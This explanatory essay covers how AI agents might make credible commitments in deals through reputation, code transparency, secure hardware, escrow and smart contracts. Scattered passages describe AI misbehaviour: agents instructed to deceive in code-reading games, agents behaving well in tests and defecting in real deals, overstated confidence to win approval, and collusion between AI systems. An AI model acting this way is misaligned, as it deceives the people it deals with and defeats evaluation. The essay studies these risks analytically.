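Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the expected number of rounds is two, counting the current one. The same threshold applies to a translation agent that already has the retailer's money, since it too chooses between payoffs of 3 and 2.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain, because two agents that expect each other to cheat will still cheat. Cooperation also depends on neither side knowing which order will be the last. If both sides know that Friday's order is the last, the translation agent has no future business to lose on Friday. The retailer can foresee this, so the order before it is no safer, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Announcing the date an agent will be retired could have this effect.

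Permanent punishment also treats every failure alike. An honest agent that fails one job in twenty by accident has a better than even chance of failing at least once within 14 jobs, and the first failure ends the relationship. A more forgiving rule would preserve the relationship but also weaken the deterrent against deliberate cheating.

So far the defector has kept its name. Suppose instead that after cheating it can shed its record with probability q and start afresh with a partner that knows nothing. With probability 1 − q the record sticks for good. A fresh start is worth 2/(1 − δ) to it and a bad record 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation requires

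2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ[2q + (1 − q)]/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − δ(2 − q), and therefore

δ ≥ 1/(2 − q)

If q is 0, this is the old threshold of 1/2. It rises to 2/3 at q = 0.5, or three rounds on average, and to 0.91 at q = 0.9, or eleven rounds. At q = 1, another round would always have to be certain, and no real relationship is certain to last forever. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if the defector gets a new chance to shed its record before every round instead of only once. The threshold is then 1/(2(1 − q)), so cooperation already fails at q = 0.5, where another round would have to be certain.

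An agent's ability to shed its record does less damage if starting over is expensive. Suppose shedding the record always works but costs F. Cheating then gains the agent 1 now and costs it F in the next round, if there is one, so cooperation holds if δF is at least 1. A deposit that newcomers forfeit on breach could impose such a cost, as could a period when they get only small orders, but honest newcomers would have to accept the same terms.

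### What a record attaches to

An AI agent can be easier to separate from its record than a human translator, who can't easily shed a name or a memory. The agent's owner can copy it and give each copy a new name, so the next customer gets the same behaviour with no history attached. The owner can also retrain the agent or put another model behind the same name, so that a good record describes a system that no longer exists.

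*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes three tools for this problem. The first is identity binding, which verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Services such as banks already verify their users, but agents have no comparable system for checking one another.

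Certification covers claims about an agent that someone can verify and later revoke, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects and how much autonomy it has. A certificate showing that the translation agent has a working scheduler would help the retailer spot an empty promise. An agent ID holds this kind of information. It identifies one instance, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools, because two instances of the same model can behave differently.

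Each way of attaching the record has a drawback. A record attached to an instance disappears when the owner starts another. One attached to the underlying model would count against every company that uses that model for what one of them did. A record attached to the translation company survives copying and retraining, and so keeps q low, but the retailer can infer less from it about how a newly installed model will behave. Everyone also depends on another party, the intermediary that holds the identities, and none of this works unless the other side recognises the ID.

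### A public registry in 2026

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries. It has been running since January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). It gives each agent an identity and lets clients post reviews. A third part, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running in May, when Xiong, Li and colleagues finished collecting data from Ethereum and two other blockchains for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

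| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of them. The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but someone who controls many accounts can pose as a group of independent reviewers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. At the median cost per review, a thousand reviews on Base total $2.70. If the next customer pays $400 in advance, that is a small price for a new reputation, so F in the repeated game is far too low.

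Identities in the registry are also transferable, so a company could build up a good record and sell it to someone who intends to exploit it.

Honest reviews would still be hard to compare, because one client may record how often a service was online and another how often it succeeded. Xiong and colleagues found that a single extreme entry can shift an agent's overall score. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models that chose their own criteria for trust also revised them from one episode to the next, though they looked mainly at consistency and willingness to compromise.

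A registry could accept only reviews that come with proof of a paid job. The standard has a field for such proof, but *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of reviews contain neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Requiring proof would make fake reviews more expensive, but an owner could still buy its own services through a second account. *AgentValve* instead limits payments to a group by how much trust honest agents have extended to it. Fake agents cannot raise this limit by vouching for one another, however many there are. The limit does not help if an honest agent has trusted a dishonest group.

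### How long it takes to notice a small lie

Even truthful records may take a long time to expose an agent that cheats only slightly. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that knows its chance of success and reports it before acting. Its principal approves the action only if the report is high enough, and the agent's reward depends on both accuracy and approval. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the principal requires 90%. If accuracy is scored by squared error, reporting 90% lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.01 times the weight on accuracy, so the agent gains by overstating whenever approval is worth more than that.

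The principal can compare the agent's reported chance of success with the share of jobs that succeed. Lovén and colleagues prove that detecting an overstatement of size D this way takes on the order of 1/D² jobs. By the bound in their proof, about 600 jobs are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1, and about 2,400 to detect one of 0.05, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. The result assumes independent jobs with the same chance of success, outcomes that the principal can observe, and reports well away from 0 and 1. If the agent claims certainty, the number falls to the order of 1/D, because one failure proves the claim false.

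The theorem concerns reports of confidence, and a retailer can detect a missing delivery after a single Friday. But the same arithmetic applies to a translation agent that would fail one job in ten despite honest effort and deliberately skimps on another one in ten. Each skimped job can pass for an accident and leave the record clean, which has the same effect as a higher q. A retailer that orders ten translations a year would need 60 years to collect 600 observations. Sixty such retailers could collect them in one year if they all reported truthfully and the translation company did not change the model behind its agent that year.

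## Can agents bind themselves by showing each other their code?

A track record takes time to build, and it only describes what an agent did before. If the retailer could read the program that decides whether the translation agent delivers, it would not need a record, and the two could cooperate even if they never met again. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this idea into a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and then chooses a move for its owner. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

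### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's best-known program, CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose the retailer submits CliqueBot and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| The translation company submits | CliqueBot's move | The company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperate | 2 |
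| A program that always cooperates | Defect | 0 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | 1 |

The company can get 3 only if its program defects while the retailer's cooperates. But a program that defects against CliqueBot can't have the same text as CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects too and the company gets 1. The company therefore does best by submitting an exact copy of CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to the retailer, so two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium, and both sides get 2 in a game they play only once.

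This cooperation is fragile. If an engineer at the translation company adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs still work the same way, but each finds a mismatch, so both defect and each side gets 1. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree on every character in advance and install every update together. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

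### Cooperating on proof

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a more flexible program in 2022. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It checks every proof of up to k symbols in a fixed system of arithmetic, which can describe programs because a program can be encoded as a number. It cooperates if one of these proofs shows that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

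*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what DupocBot does against various opponents. It defects against a program that always defects, because the proof system proves only true statements and so DupocBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate. If k is large enough, it finds such a proof for a program that always cooperates, and cooperates with it. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can score more than 2 against it.

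It is harder to predict what two copies of DupocBot will do against each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same thing about it. This seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, so one might expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows otherwise. Let φ be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

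1. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is true.
2. The proof system can prove step 1, because it follows from the program's text.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ.
4. A proof of φ therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which means "if ψ is provable, then φ is true". Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that ψ is provable. Combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ, and by step 1, φ is then true. The system has now shown that if ψ is provable, φ is true. This is what ψ means, so the system has proved ψ, and φ follows.

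DupocBot needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in 2019. This version guarantees cooperation for every k above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues show that the threshold exists but do not calculate it. They also prove what DupocBot would do instead of running it, because searching through all those proofs would be impractical.

### Running the other program

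A program could also simulate the other one and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever makes a move.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) credits Caspar Oesterheld with a 2019 solution that adds some randomness. In a simple version, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without simulating anything, and every run above it copies that move. If ε is 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average.

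Against this program, an opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is less than 2 whenever ε is below 1/2, and only 1.1 when ε is 0.05. Defecting some of the time does not help either. Simulation therefore avoids both CliqueBot's sensitivity to how code is written and DupocBot's search for proofs. But it requires programs the other side can run with little computation, on the same inputs they will receive in the actual deal.

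Reading arbitrary code has worked less well in practice. According to Glass, programs in an open tournament in 2013 received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

### What the theory can and cannot settle

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, the reverse of DupocBot's default. Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when the two programs play each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every value of k. With the retailer's payoffs, CupodBot's owner gets 0 and DupocBot's owner gets 3.

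The proof uses the symmetry between the two programs: swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. Because the proof system treats the two words alike, the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. The swap turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, and each program follows its default. The same symmetry shows that, for large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other even though their default is to cooperate.

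Even specialists can get such arguments wrong when the program is only a few lines long. Critch and his co-authors discussed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone. If the program proved that sentence, it would defect, so the "if" part would be false and the sentence would be true. Because a proof of the sentence would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

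Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust those agents, but they still need to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

The theory settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search found nothing, which is an unsolved problem in logic. One of the twelve, for example, cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, so it cooperates with DupocBot only after failing to find a proof that it is facing CupodBot. If proving that failure takes more than k symbols, DupocBot won't find the proof and will defect against a partner that cooperates.

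### How much do agents need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that have only partial information about each other. They used eight short programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With full information, some equilibria had complete cooperation, others had complete defection, and one had mutual cooperation 61% of the time. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation.

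Next, they gave each program only the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed, from 0 to 1. They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

Each level of caution had a transparency threshold above which full cooperation was an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. When programs had to be 80% sure and learned about each other's behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation appeared at 0.48. Programs that had to be 50% sure needed a transparency of only 0.14, while those that had to be certain needed full transparency.

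These results depend partly on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation with complete information, and partial information no longer produced a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to model collusion between AI systems, so they see its rise as a possible danger.

### Language models as readers and writers

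Although formal proofs work for short programs written for the purpose, a language model can attempt to judge almost any program, with no guarantee of being right. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read such programs. Models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84.2% when they also scrambled all other names in the code. Asking models to reason step by step helped a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models made more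 mistakes on programs that used randomness.

Newer models may do better, but the test was fairly easy. It involved a single, fully cooperative partner, and nobody had written the programs to fool their reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the Kimi K2 model write programs for ten matches in a row, each lasting ten rounds. Before each match, the agents could read the program their opponent had used in the previous one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some (the cooperative agents) to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outperform them. The cooperative agents lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

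The researchers also simulated which types of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether code alone can support cooperation. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and relied on it less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. That strategy works because the players meet again, so it would not help the retailer in a single deal.

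Glass drops the code altogether. In his game, each player writes its strategy in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Nine strategies met in every combination, with each taking both roles. Five of them show the pattern:

| Strategy | Rule when it is the dictator | Total payoff |
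|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative players, but not with those who are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The strategies that did best shared selectively, but they did not always share with each other. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other because one punishes players who always share and the other protects them.

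GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. But the judge still had to interpret rules that left the decision open. When Mirror meets another Mirror, both sharing and both taking fit the rule. The judge chose sharing, which Glass thinks is what the rule's author intended. Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, but whether two Mirrors share depends on how a model interprets their rule.

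Glass's payoffs also favour sharing, because they make each additional unit worth less than the one before. If every unit were worth the same, splitting the 60 would create no gain. Agents also cannot break a promise in this game, since the judge carries out whatever each strategy specifies.

### From short programs to neural networks

Most AI agents today run on a language model, a neural network with billions of numerical weights. Those weights contain no readable instruction such as "deliver if paid". Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and such networks, and hope that research on interpreting a network's internal workings will help close it. Nobody can currently give DupocBot a proof that a large language model will deliver the translation regardless of what it reads along the way.

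The retailer could test the model instead, but testing covers only some inputs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that code-reading achieves nothing if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. Leaving aside randomised choices of program, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They give testing as an example, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can behave well in the test and defect in the deal.

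A short program around the model would be easier to read. For example, the translation agent could write its descriptions with a language model while 20 lines of ordinary code send the files when payment arrives. The retailer could check those 20 lines but would still not know whether the translations were good. The code would also have to control the files, so that the model could not withhold them.

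The company could also show the retailer one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses of the approach, along with code that outsiders cannot fully inspect. Tennenholtz rules out the problem by assuming that the program each player reads is the one that plays.

A cancellation clause makes a promise harder to prove. If an agent's code includes the rule "deliver unless my owner cancels", DupocBot cannot prove that the agent will deliver, because delivery depends on what the owner does.

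Showing code can also make an agent easier to exploit. If the retailer's program reveals that it will pay up to $600 for the translation, the translation agent has little reason to accept $400. If a program always cooperates, publishing it gives others a reason to defect. DupocBot is safe to publish because knowing how it works does not help anyone cheat it. The retailer might therefore publish the rule by which it keeps a deal and keep its bargaining limits private.

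### What secure hardware can prove

Remote attestation deals with the problem of swapped code. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where software can run without the machine's operator reading or altering it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The translation company loads its program into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software does.
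3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key linked to the chip.
4. The retailer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected.

If they match, the retailer knows that the program it read is running in a genuine protected area. The same method can cover a language model's weights, or a computer that hosts a contract between two agents. According to Schlegel and Sun, running language models this way on NVIDIA's Hopper chips reduces performance by less than 7%.

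But a matching fingerprint can confirm only that the translation agent still uses the model the retailer tested last week, and that model may behave differently on next week's product list. As with CliqueBot, even the smallest update breaks the match, and someone then has to inspect the new version.

Attestation also covers only what happens inside the protected area. The company could still switch the machine off after taking the money, or run a second, unattested agent that controls the finished files. The fingerprint does not show whether information entering the program, such as a message that payment has failed, is true.

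The hardware also has weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that extract secrets by observing a processor's timing, its memory access or the instructions it runs in advance. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge the attestation. The retailer therefore depends less on the translation company's word and more on the chipmaker and whoever inspected the code.

### Forgetting as a form of commitment

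Schlegel and Sun suggest that an agent could also use this hardware to commit to forgetting a piece of information, so nobody would need to predict what the agent would do with it.

Suppose the translation company wants to sell the retailer a specialised glossary. The retailer wants to read the glossary before paying, but after reading it, the retailer no longer needs to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. With secure hardware, the retailer's agent could read the glossary inside the protected area, report only "buy" or "don't buy", and then lose everything it had read unless the retailer bought. The translation company would have to check the code that controls what leaves the protected area and what the hardware erases. That code is simpler than the agent's neural network, which the company would not need to understand.

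Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Schlegel and Sun imagine a shop that sells the same item to one customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1.

If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 and then doubles the price for a customer who bought. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to them. The shop then earns 0.9 over the two days with probability 0.4. With probability 0.3, the item is worth between 0.3 and 0.6, and the shop earns 0.3 on the second day only. Its expected revenue is

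0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If the shop verifiably forgets the customer, it charges 0.5 each day. Half of all customers would pay that, so its expected revenue over the two days is 0.5. Buying on the first day no longer leads to a higher price on the second, so the customer has no reason to delay buying. The shop could get the same result by binding itself to a fixed price, but here it only has to prove that it has kept no record.

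*Conditional Recall* is a theoretical paper, and its examples assume that forgetting works perfectly. In practice, even the answer "don't buy" reveals something about the glossary, and an attack on the hardware might reveal more. Forgetting can also remove a useful deterrent. Schlegel and Sun point out that a reputation for toughness has no effect on someone who cannot remember it. For the same reason, a retailer that forgets its past deals cannot refuse to rehire a translator that cheated it.

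Forgetting also doesn't ensure payment. In Schlegel and Sun's version of Arrow's paradox, a spy sells a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The buyer pays before checking the list, for example through an intermediary, and gets a refund only after forgetting the names.

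## Can escrow and smart contracts secure a bargain between agents?

In Schlegel and Sun's spy story, an intermediary holds the buyer's payment in escrow while the buyer inspects the list. The retailer and the translation company could use escrow too. The retailer would need an intermediary that won't keep the money for itself and a reliable way to tell whether the files are good, but it would not need a record of the translation agent's past conduct or access to its code.

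### From deposit to release

Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, sets out the steps of such a deal for agents that have never met. PACT is one independent author's proposal, and he knows of no agents that use it, but it shows how much an escrowed deal has to settle in advance. The translation job would run roughly like this:

1. Both agents sign a contract that fixes the job, the price of $400, the deadline and the test the files must pass.
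2. The retailer's agent sends the $400 to the escrow holder. The translation agent adds a deposit, say $40, and a small separate fund pays for checking.
3. The translation agent does the work and submits the files with the evidence the contract requires.
4. A verifier that belongs to neither side runs the agreed test and signs a verdict.
5. If the files pass, the holder pays the translation company. If they fail, or nothing arrives by the deadline, the $400 goes back to the retailer.
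6. For a fixed period after the verdict, anyone can challenge it with evidence. The translation company gets its deposit back only when that period ends.

The holder only applies the terms, and the verifier judges the work. If the retailer's agent had to approve the release, it could reject good files and demand a discount. If the holder released the money automatically unless the retailer objected, the retailer would have to find every fault before the deadline.

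The test, like the price, must not change after the agents sign. PACT's first draft, from July 2026, recorded the test's web address but not its content, so a buyer could sign, replace the test with one that good work fails, take the seller's deposit and keep the work. The September draft records a fingerprint of the test. It also rules out tests that a seller can pass by delivering almost nothing. For example, a seller could pass the test "At least 95% of the descriptions received are correct" by delivering only one description, as long as it was correct.

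### How large the deposit must be

In the game used earlier, a translation agent that already has the retailer's money gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by delivering. Suppose it has also put down a deposit D, which it loses if someone detects the breach, and that this happens with probability q. Delivering is the better choice if

2 > 3 − qD

so D must exceed 1/q. As with the penalties discussed earlier, that means more than 1 if every breach is caught and more than 2 if half are. If only one in ten is caught, the deposit has to be more than 10, although the whole deal is worth just 2 to an honest agent.

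Checks can also wrongly fail good work. If an honest agent loses its deposit with probability f, the condition becomes D > 1/(q − f). With q at 1/2 and f at 1/10, the deposit must exceed 2.5, and honest agents lose at least 0.25 per job on average. If a check fails good and bad work equally often, no deposit is large enough to secure the bargain.

Escrow makes a smaller deposit possible because a cheat risks losing the price as well. Let P be the price, B the deposit and C what honest work costs the seller. A seller that sends worthless files saves C and loses P + B with probability q, so it does better to work honestly if

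q(P + B) ≥ C

The holder cannot observe C, but a sensible seller would not take a job that costs more than it pays. Sharma therefore puts P in place of C, which gives B ≥ P(1 − q)/q. For the $400 job:

| Share of breaches caught | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0 |
| 90% | $44 |
| 50% | $400 |
| 10% | $3,600 |

As in the game, the amount at stake must be at least the gain from cheating divided by q. A deposit of 10% of the price, which Sharma calls the conventional figure, is enough only if at least 91% of breaches are detected and proven in time. If the holder releases $200 before the verdict, that money is no longer at stake, so the deposit must be $200 larger.

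A deposit large enough to deter a breach may still be too small to compensate for one. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes the files, the holder pays out the $400, and the retailer then wins a challenge. Only the $40 deposit is left, so the retailer is $360 short. A translation agent without a scheduler would also deposit its $40 in good faith and lose it.

### What locked money costs

Having money tied up in deposits costs the translation company more than the interest does. At 10% a year, the interest on a $400 deposit held for a week is about 77 cents, but working on a hundred such jobs at once would tie up $40,000. Subcontracting ties the money up for longer, because under PACT a seller's deposit stays locked until every subcontract below it has closed.

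An agent with no capital can still trade if checks catch every breach, because the required deposit then falls to zero. Whether a buyer can afford such checks depends on the work. Sharma estimates that a buyer can check every delivery if a check costs a small fraction of a percent of the price. At around 1%, it makes sense to check only a sample, but the deposit needed to keep fraud rare approaches the price itself. Above roughly 10%, no deposit that a seller would sensibly post gives outsiders a reason to look for fraud. On a $400 job, the 10% limit is about $40. A program can count 5,000 files and confirm that they are in Portuguese for less than that, but a human translator could not read them all for that amount.

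If an agent can't fund its own deposit, its principal or a lender has to put up the money. SKALE (2026), a blockchain company, announced a service called ClawCash that it says scores AI agents' credit and funds their purchases in real time. The service is described as funding purchases, not deposits, and the figures behind it are the company's own. A borrowed deposit would deter cheating only if the agent or its owner had to repay it. If the owner can abandon the agent and register another under a new name, the lender bears the loss and the agent has nothing at stake.

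### What a smart contract can automate

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when its coded conditions are met. For the translation job, it would hold $400 in a digital currency, pay the translation company when it receives a "pass" signed by the verifier, and refund the retailer if none arrives by the deadline. No escrow company employee decides whether to release the money, so none can demand a cut for doing so.

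Smart contracts work best when both halves of a bargain are on the same blockchain. The program can then swap two tokens in a single step, and neither side has to go first. *Smart Contracts*, a 2026 law-journal article, compares this to barter and argues that it prevents opportunistic breach without trust or courts. But a program has several limits when it pays for something that is not a token, such as a translation.

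A smart contract can move only what it holds. If late files cost the retailer $3,000 in lost sales, a contract holding $440 cannot cover that loss, and it cannot force anyone to translate. The retailer would need a court to recover the rest, and whether such an agreement has legal force is a separate question.

It also needs a report of what happened outside the blockchain. The computers that run the network can confirm that $400 arrived, but they can't check whether the Portuguese is good. Programmers call the source of such facts an oracle, and they call the difficulty of trusting it the oracle problem. In another draft protocol, Stone (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of delivery among the problems that arise when both parties are software.

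PACT's first draft shows how each way of checking work shifts trust to something else. Repeating the computation works only for tasks that give the same result every time. With attested hardware, the parties trust the chipmaker. With a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, they trust the proof system, and Sharma considered such proofs practical only for models of up to about a billion parameters. Neither the hardware nor the cryptographic proof would show that a description reads well. A panel of jurors can judge quality, but the outcome then depends on what the jurors gain from judging honestly. A formal proof that the work meets a specification could also trigger release of the escrow, if someone can write the specification.

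The seller also has a motive to corrupt the check. Before release, a translation agent that has sent worthless files stands to lose up to $440, so it would pay up to that much for a false "pass". PACT requires a verifier that is not a party to the deal, and checks this by comparing identifiers. That stops the translation company from appointing itself but may miss a second company that it owns. The seller can also bribe outsiders who discover a fraud, whenever it can offer more than the official reward. Sharma would pay every independent discoverer the full reward, so that buying their silence costs more, and would let the buyer bring challenges itself. He concedes that a determined seller can still buy off a single discoverer.

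The code may also be wrong. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and diverted ether worth more than $50 million. The code ran as written, but its developers had not meant to allow this. Written rules can have similar gaps. PACT's July draft had no rule for returning a seller's deposit and none for a seller that delivers nothing, so the buyer's money could have stayed locked forever. Reviewers found many of the draft's faults while it was still on paper. Once a program holds money, it can be corrected only if someone has the power to change it, and that person then has the residual control that Grossman and Hart describe.

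Finally, a mistaken payment may be impossible to undo. A card network can reverse a charge, but once a blockchain transfer is final, the money comes back only if the recipient returns it. PACT would therefore require each payment system to state how it handles reversals, including those requested after a transfer is final. The DAO's investors recovered their money only because most of the Ethereum network adopted new software that moved it, and the retailer could not expect the network to do that for $400.

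### Who decides the order

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) made an early case for binding AI agents with cryptography and smart contracts. They argued that research on cooperation between agents often assumes a trustworthy mediator, which these tools could replace. They worked mostly for blockchain organisations, but much of what they report from that industry is cautionary.

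A block producer decides the order in which a blockchain processes transactions, and it sees what others have committed to before those commitments take effect. It can simulate the outcome and insert its own transaction just before or after. Suppose an agent commits to buy a token at any price up to $1.10 while the token trades at $1.00. The block producer can buy first, push the price to $1.10 and sell to the agent. This is profitable because the agent's commitment holds. The industry calls such gains maximal extractable value.

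The same paper uses two drivers at a crossing to show what a deposit can and cannot prevent. A random signal tells each driver what to do. A driver told to proceed with caution while the other has stopped gets 6 by obeying and 7 by speeding, so a deposit of more than 1 is enough to make it obey. But a driver could bribe whoever runs the signal to favour it every time, which would raise its average payoff from about 4.3 to 7. Because the signal is supposed to be random, a run of favourable signals does not prove a bribe. A driver could also alter its car to misread the signal. In both cases the driver keeps its deposit, because nobody has visibly disobeyed.

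Deposits also fail when a single breach is worth far more than usual. Sun and colleagues found that most working systems let agents act and penalise cheating afterwards, because proving correct behaviour in advance takes too much computation. They cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited the gap between what a breach could gain and what it cost, causing a $20 million loss. A $40 deposit sized for ordinary orders has the same weakness if the retailer gives the translation agent its unreleased product catalogue and a competitor offers $5,000 for it.

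### What agents can use in 2026

Current payment protocols mostly prove that an agent was allowed to pay and that it did. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does this with signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A user who will be absent signs a set of limits beforehand, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within them. The signed mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what each party saw.

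This would protect the retailer if its agent tried to spend $4,000 instead of $400, but it would not ensure that the retailer got its files, because AP2 has no escrow and no check on delivery. AP2 also does not cover dispute resolution or delegation from one agent to another. Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks how ready websites are for AI agents, reported large lists of partners but no verified production use by third parties as of 28 July.

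x402 is a protocol for paying over the web. A website answers a request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and a service called a facilitator confirms it. According to PayAI's documentation, the confirmation records whether the payment succeeded, the transaction, the network and the payer. It has no field for whether the buyer received what it paid for. An individual draft circulated through the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, points out that the basic protocol also does not define what happens before or after a payment, such as a reversal.

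Some versions of x402 are more flexible. One lets the buyer authorise a maximum and, as Cloudflare explains, sets the actual charge later according to use. The buyer then depends on that use being measured honestly, though the charge cannot exceed the maximum. Another version holds money in escrow, but according to x402's own description, its purpose is to let sellers collect many small charges in batches. This reduces the number of transactions but does not check whether the work was done properly.

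PACT would fill this gap, but it is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharma has published a program that checks whether contracts are well formed, but he knows of no escrow service, buyer or seller that exchanges messages under the protocol. His modest test of success is whether two independently built escrow services can settle deals between differently built agents. Sharma's first draft lists rival designs, including ERC-8183 and Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which combine escrow on a blockchain with agents that evaluate the work.

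In June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai said that two AI agents had signed the first Ricardian contract between agents, an agreement written as both legal prose and executable code. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract* gives their account. ClawBank, which sets up legal entities and bank accounts for agents, told its agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents settled on a logo with a single milestone, negotiated the price and acceptance terms, signed electronically and linked the document to a smart contract from Shodai.

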